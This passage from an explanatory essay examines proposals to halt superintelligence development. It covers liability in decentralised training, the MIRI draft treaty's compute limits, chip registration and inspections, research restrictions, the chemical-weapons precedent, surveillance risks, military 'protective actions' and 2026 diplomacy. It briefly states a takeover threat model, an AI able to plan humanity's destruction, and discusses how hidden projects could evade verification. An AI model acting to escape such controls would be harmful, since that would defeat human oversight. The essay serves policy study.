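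**People who only write the code** are poor targets for prosecution. Google DeepMind's researchers published DiLoCo, but that doesn't make them responsible for everyone who uses it, and companies can use the same methods to link their own data centres. An American court would also have to consider the First Amendment, and prosecutors in the Tornado Cash case said they were not charging Roman Storm for writing code. A developer who also ran a validator or recruited participants would have a weaker defence.

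Participants who lend computers each contribute too little to break a compute limit alone. The Covenant run had at least 70 participants, so the average share was at most 6.8 × 10^21 operations, about 1/1,500 of 10^25. A ban would therefore have to count the operations of the whole run and make it an offence to join knowingly. American conspiracy law already works roughly like this, since people can be guilty of agreeing to commit a crime even if their own part is small. Proving what a participant knew would be difficult, but a regulator could publish a notice naming a forbidden run, and anyone who continued after reading it would struggle to claim they didn't know it was forbidden. A cloud company that rented chips to a participant might still know nothing about the run.

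**The token issuer**, where there is one, pays for the work. The Covenant participants earned TAO, which they had to sell to cover $50 an hour in rent. TAO fell 15 percent when Covenant AI announced its departure, before partly recovering. A government could forbid exchanges to trade a token that funds illegal training, and most exchanges would probably obey, like the companies that cut off Tornado Cash. But Bittensor also pays for many other kinds of AI work, so the ban would hurt people uninvolved in the run. The ban would not affect volunteers who lend their computers.

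## A draft treaty to halt superintelligence and how it would be checked

A company in China can ignore a US ban, and a training network with participants in many countries can partly escape it. In November 2025, four MIRI researchers published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty meant to cover both. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China stopped too, but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

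### Who would decide

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could admit others later. The Council would act by consensus, so either country could block the other. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body would coordinate inspections and write the detailed rules. Its director-general could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

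Other members could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but they would have no vote. This allows quick decisions and probably reflects who has power over AI, but it gives members such as France or India little say over rules that would bind them. In return, they would get access to hardware, because only members could own large groups of AI chips or buy the equipment to make them.

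Taiwan is a special problem because its company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, but China claims the island and would object to Taiwan signing as a state. The drafters suggest copying an existing nuclear arrangement. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits international inspectors under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

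### The limits on training

The treaty text defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, so the drafters add a presumption that anyone who trains a model beyond the limits without permission is trying to build one. An enforcer would only have to prove how much computing power the developer used, and could avoid the arguments about human performance that are likely under the Sanders–Casar bill.

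| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run in writing |
| Above 10^24 | Forbidden |
| Above 10^23, for further training of a model older than the treaty | Forbidden |

The upper limit is a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill. By the earlier estimate, Kimi K2.5 used nearly six times the limit. The drafters set it low to leave a margin for unexpected abilities and better training methods. The technical body could make exceptions for work such as self-driving cars, medical technology and safety tests.

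In the middle band, a developer would have to show inspectors all the training code and data and use only methods on an approved list. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model's abilities looked worrying.

The treaty would let people keep using existing models. The drafters counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025, and they accept that nobody can stop people from running those with published weights. They think large modifications can be prevented. Fine-tuning Kimi K2.5 with 1 percent of its original compute would take about 5.8 × 10^22 operations and need approval. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B with the same percentage would take 3.8 × 10^23, which the treaty would forbid.

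Covenant-72B, the largest completed training run spread across many owners' computers, used about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, which puts it in the middle band. But the inspectors must be physically present at the training facility, and a run with at least 70 participants has no single facility, so the rule would probably prohibit such runs in practice.

### Finding and registering the chips

These limits would mean little without control of the hardware. The unit of measurement is Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip. Any group of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. The drafters assume that each chip does about 10^15 useful operations a second, which gives:

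16 × 10^15 = 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second

At that speed, a group just within the limit would reach 10^22 operations in about a week and 10^24 in two years. A hobbyist could therefore train small models freely, while a forbidden run would be impractically slow.

The draft treaty covers shared training by counting chips in different places as one group if their owners network them to work together, however slow the connection. A Covenant participant would usually have exceeded the limit alone, since eight of Nvidia's B200s amount to about 18 H100s. The memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes also affects published models. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3.1 Pro needs 2,800 gigabytes, so a company would have to run it in a monitored facility. Kimi K2.5 needs 1,040 gigabytes, which is just low enough to run it outside one.

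Each government would have 120 days to find these groups of chips, declare them and move them into monitored facilities where necessary. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, and large data centres could stay where they were. Governments would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until officials had certified their destruction.

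The 120-day deadline looks unrealistic for the smallest groups of chips. Under the drafters' own timetable, authorities would register sites with 10,000 H100s on the first day and those with 1,000 by the tenth, but would have until the second year to register groups of 16. Satellites can spot the big sites, but officials would depend on sales records, compulsory reporting and informers to find the small ones.

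New chips would be easier to track. Inspectors would follow them from the factory to a declared data centre, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Barnett and colleagues say a halt might require the ability to restrict three things: the training of new models, the further training of finished models, and the use of finished models. Restricting use matters if somebody has already built a dangerous model. They also grade the tools for doing this by readiness. Governments could track chip shipments and inspect data centres with existing technology. Chips that report their own location or block forbidden work get the lowest grade, meaning that no working prototype exists.

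The treaty would therefore start with on-site inspectors. They could install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and rerun a sample of the declared work to check that the results matched. They could also limit the connections between chips, since training a model requires much faster connections than running a finished one. If the technical body still couldn't tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off. The drafters expect chips with adequate built-in controls to take another two to five years to develop.

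Barnett and colleagues also describe a simpler plan, a worldwide moratorium on making new AI chips. Rival states could easily check that a factory had closed, without inspecting anyone's computers. But existing chips would still work, and the world would lose whatever benefits new ones could have brought.

Monitoring the use of models is the weakest part of the scheme. In August 2025 the MIRI drafters thought it was not obvious that existing models could do much to speed up the creation of superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training. By June 2026 one of them expected AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement took effect. Inspectors would then also need to know what models were being used for, on far more chips.

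### Restrictions on research

The drafters assume that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to a single chip in about two and a half years to stay equally strict. The treaty would therefore restrict work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on more efficient AI chips and on ways to manufacture them. It would also restrict work on decentralised training.

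The technical body would classify this research as either controlled, meaning it could continue under supervision, or prohibited. Governments would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited work. Such a law would face First Amendment challenges in the United States. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate science, would stay legal as long as it didn't advance general abilities.

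*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that could help enforce these restrictions. Scher, who also worked on the treaty, calls whistleblowing minimally invasive and warns that some other methods would need extremely careful safeguards. The table shows some of the measures, ordered roughly from least to most intrusive.

| What inspectors would use | Main limit |
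|---|---|
| Reports from whistleblowers | Somebody inside has to come forward |
| Signed statements from several employees that no banned work is under way | Ineffective against a highly competent cheat |
| Research records, on request | Weaker evidence than a resident auditor provides |
| Automated review of code | The reviewing AI has to be reliable |
| Review of training runs for new methods | Covers only monitored chips |
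| Resident auditors and monitoring software on work computers | Cover only declared organisations |
| Scans of what people ask AI models and what the models answer | Need nearly all relevant chips under monitoring |
| Searches of property, files and computers | Inspectors need a suspect first |
| Lie detectors | Scientists have not established that they are reliable |

Scher cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100s, which is half the number anyone could own without registering them. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all such small groups of chips. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and a researcher testing an idea at larger scale would need more chips and be easier to notice.

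A legal ban would also discourage people from doing the research even before inspections began. Scher guesses that effort on the most advanced research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. The estimate seems plausible for companies, which need investors and staff, but may be too optimistic for governments, whose researchers can work in secret with official protection.

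### Secret projects

Scher considers hidden data centres the hardest problem and is unsure how easy it would be to verify the research limits. The MIRI drafters estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If the true number were 100,000 and authorities found 99 percent of them, a group that gathered the remaining 1,000 could reach the 10^24 limit in about 12 days, on the drafters' assumptions.

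That would be a serious breach, but it wouldn't necessarily produce a dangerous model, since the limit includes a safety margin. A run of 10^26 operations on the same chips would take more than three years, during which an employee might talk or an intelligence service might notice. This answer to the objection depends on how far secret research could reduce the computation that training needs. If it did so a hundredfold, the run would take only 12 days.

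Both MIRI papers rely heavily on whistleblowers here. The treaty would void confidentiality agreements that stopped people from reporting violations, and members would have to offer whistleblowers and their families asylum. Scher also raises the possibility of rewards. The US financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. That works for fraud at a company, but a Chinese engineer who reported a state project to the Americans would be taking a much greater risk, and the Chinese government would probably see a reward as a bribe to betray the country.

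### The Chemical Weapons Convention

Much of the draft treaty's inspection system comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. The convention is a good precedent because it also regulates private industry. Phosgene, for example, is used to make plastics and was a poison gas in the First World War. Countries must declare any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes a year, and international inspectors can visit it.

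The system worked well for the weapons and factories that members declared. They reported 97 chemical weapons factories and verifiably destroyed most of them. By 2023 they had also destroyed all their declared stockpiles, about 72,000 tonnes. The system has been less effective against undeclared weapons. Syria joined in 2013 and handed over its declared stock, but investigators later concluded that its air force had used the nerve agent sarin again in 2017.

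A member of the convention that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection at any site in that country's territory, and the accused country has no right to refuse. The convention's executive council can stop an inspection only by a three-quarters vote. According to Scher, no member has ever demanded a challenge inspection. The threat of inspection may have deterred some violations, but governments may also be reluctant to make a public accusation that inspectors might fail to confirm.

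The draft AI treaty would have a weaker inspection rule than the Chemical Weapons Convention. Inspectors would get access within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country, but only if the Executive Council agreed by consensus. The United States and China could therefore each veto an inspection of their own sites. This is a serious flaw, because they are the two countries most capable of running a secret project. Under the draft, each would also gather its own intelligence on the other, as both already do. A rule like the chemical convention's would be better, although both countries might refuse to sign a treaty that contained it.

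Large-scale AI training, like chemical production, needs industrial plants and materials that inspectors can count. AI research is more like biology, where a small laboratory can do dangerous work that looks innocent from outside. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a very large weapons programme after helping to write it. The contrast with chemical weapons suggests that some inspections are much better than none, even if they miss violations like Syria's.

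The chemical precedent is less encouraging in other respects. Thirty tonnes of phosgene will be as dangerous next year as they are now, but 10^24 operations will probably produce a better model next year than they do today. The great powers could also give up poison gas without losing much military strength, because they had other weapons. A government that expected superintelligence to decide the balance of power would be giving up far more.

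### Abuse of surveillance

The treaty would give governments a register of chips, access to training data and a reason to follow the careers of thousands of researchers. American and Chinese officials could interview people who had worked on restricted topics. A government could harass a critic by claiming to suspect them of forbidden research, and Scher lists political repression among the dangers.

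The drafters concede the risk but think the present course is worse. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed the company, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They also point out that the United States already inspects nuclear plants and restricts publication on nuclear weapons. They suggest narrow powers, public reporting and control by several countries for their own system.

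This is a strong reply to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but anyone who doesn't would be accepting decades of surveillance to prevent something that might not happen. The safeguards would also protect some researchers better than others. An American researcher could challenge an abusive search in an independent court, while a Chinese researcher would have little protection from the government conducting it. Limits on chips raise fewer of these problems than limits on research, because an inspector can count machines in a warehouse without reading anyone's research notes.

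### Outsiders and the use of force

Countries that stayed out would face an embargo on AI chips and the machines that make them. They could still rent chips in member countries, under monitoring. If a member suspected another of cheating, the accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. The Council could then require more monitoring, call for sanctions or make the country give up hardware.

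The last step is a "protective action." A member with credible evidence of a project aimed at superintelligence could sabotage it by hacking, seize its chips or bomb the site, whether or not the target had joined the treaty. The attacker would have to publish its reasons and stop once the threat was over, and couldn't annex territory. Other members would agree not to retaliate. The Council would review each action, but the attacker wouldn't need its permission beforehand.

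The drafters cite two precedents: Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. They think states would act in self-defence anyway, so written conditions could at least restrain them. Their legal argument is weaker, because Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack. A treaty also can't remove the rights of countries that never joined it.

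Mistakes are a more practical danger. Suppose that analysts examine 1,000 buildings with suspicious power use, of which two are secret data centres. If they identify both but wrongly flag 1 percent of the others, a country that bombed every flagged building would hit the two data centres and about ten unrelated buildings. Inspectors could identify the false alarms in a day if the country being inspected let them in. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over weapons that inspectors had not found and that did not exist.

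Like the air strikes that Yudkowsky proposed, protective actions would be a credible threat mainly against weaker states, which are the least likely to build a superintelligence first.

### Leaving the treaty and ending the halt

A member could leave after 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year, it would have to remove or disable its large groups of chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. A great power seems very unlikely to do this, since a government that left because it no longer trusted the others would hardly give up its equipment first. The drafters mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's data centres, but leave them out of the treaty text.

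The treaty has no end date. Its drafters would consider lifting the restrictions once researchers had a years-long record of solving problems in controlling AI and broadly agreed that their methods would work on a superintelligence. They would also want strong protection against misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to build the system. The treaty's Council could decide whether these conditions hold, since it can amend the treaty, while the signers of the 2025 statement have no such body. Either of the Council's first two members could also keep the halt in force indefinitely by refusing to lift it.

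### Diplomacy in 2026

The drafters admit that the political will for their treaty does not exist, and they outline gradual steps towards it. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration on responsible AI and a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure lines between officials, share confidential lists of data centres and give advance notice of the largest training runs. The two countries would negotiate limits and test the inspections only after taking these steps.

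President Trump's "globalist scheme" speech at the UN on 22 September 2026 seemed to rule out even the first steps toward such a treaty. He said his government would monitor AI through the Department of Justice, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He also wants to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The American government will use the new term in its documents, according to the South Korean news report *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다* (정, 2026). In official American usage, a treaty against superintelligence would then sound like a treaty against AI in general.

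The industry was more divided over controls than the speech might suggest. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were on their way to the UN to ask for oversight. *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that executives linked to both companies and to SpaceX had urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to press ahead. Trump's response that month was an agreement with leading executives that relied mainly on self-regulation.

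Trump still negotiated with Xi Jinping. After they met in September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump mentioned "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China, in its account, called for AI to stay under human control.

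The incident channel resembles the secure lines in the drafters' second stage. Neither government is reported to have offered a list of data centres or advance notice of training runs, which inspectors would need to check anything. But Trump objected at the UN to a global scheme, and a deal between two leaders may appeal to him more. The drafters' two-member Council would suit that preference better than anything the UN has proposed.

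France took a broader approach with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November. It promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reported that it set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that neither the United States nor China had signed. Two weeks later President Emmanuel Macron said the signers included 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He argued that companies should have to accept the Call's principles before selling in a market.

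Macron's other plans would conflict with the MIRI treaty. In September he proposed that countries pool money and computing power to build an advanced open-source model, so they wouldn't depend on America or China. The treaty would forbid training such a model. His proposal shows why other countries might resist a halt run by Washington and Beijing, since it would keep them behind America and China.

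António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, made the most specific request. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, he asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He wanted shared safety measures, common tests and basic transparency. The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common methods to "evaluate and verify risks", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

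Guterres did not ask for a ban or a limit on training. Common tests would still help a later treaty, because governments would already have trained inspectors and agreed on what counts as a dangerous result. Participants at the summit also proposed regional pools of chips for poorer countries. These pools could fit the MIRI plan well, since a few shared sites are easier to monitor than many private ones. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade Washington and Beijing to meet the deadline.
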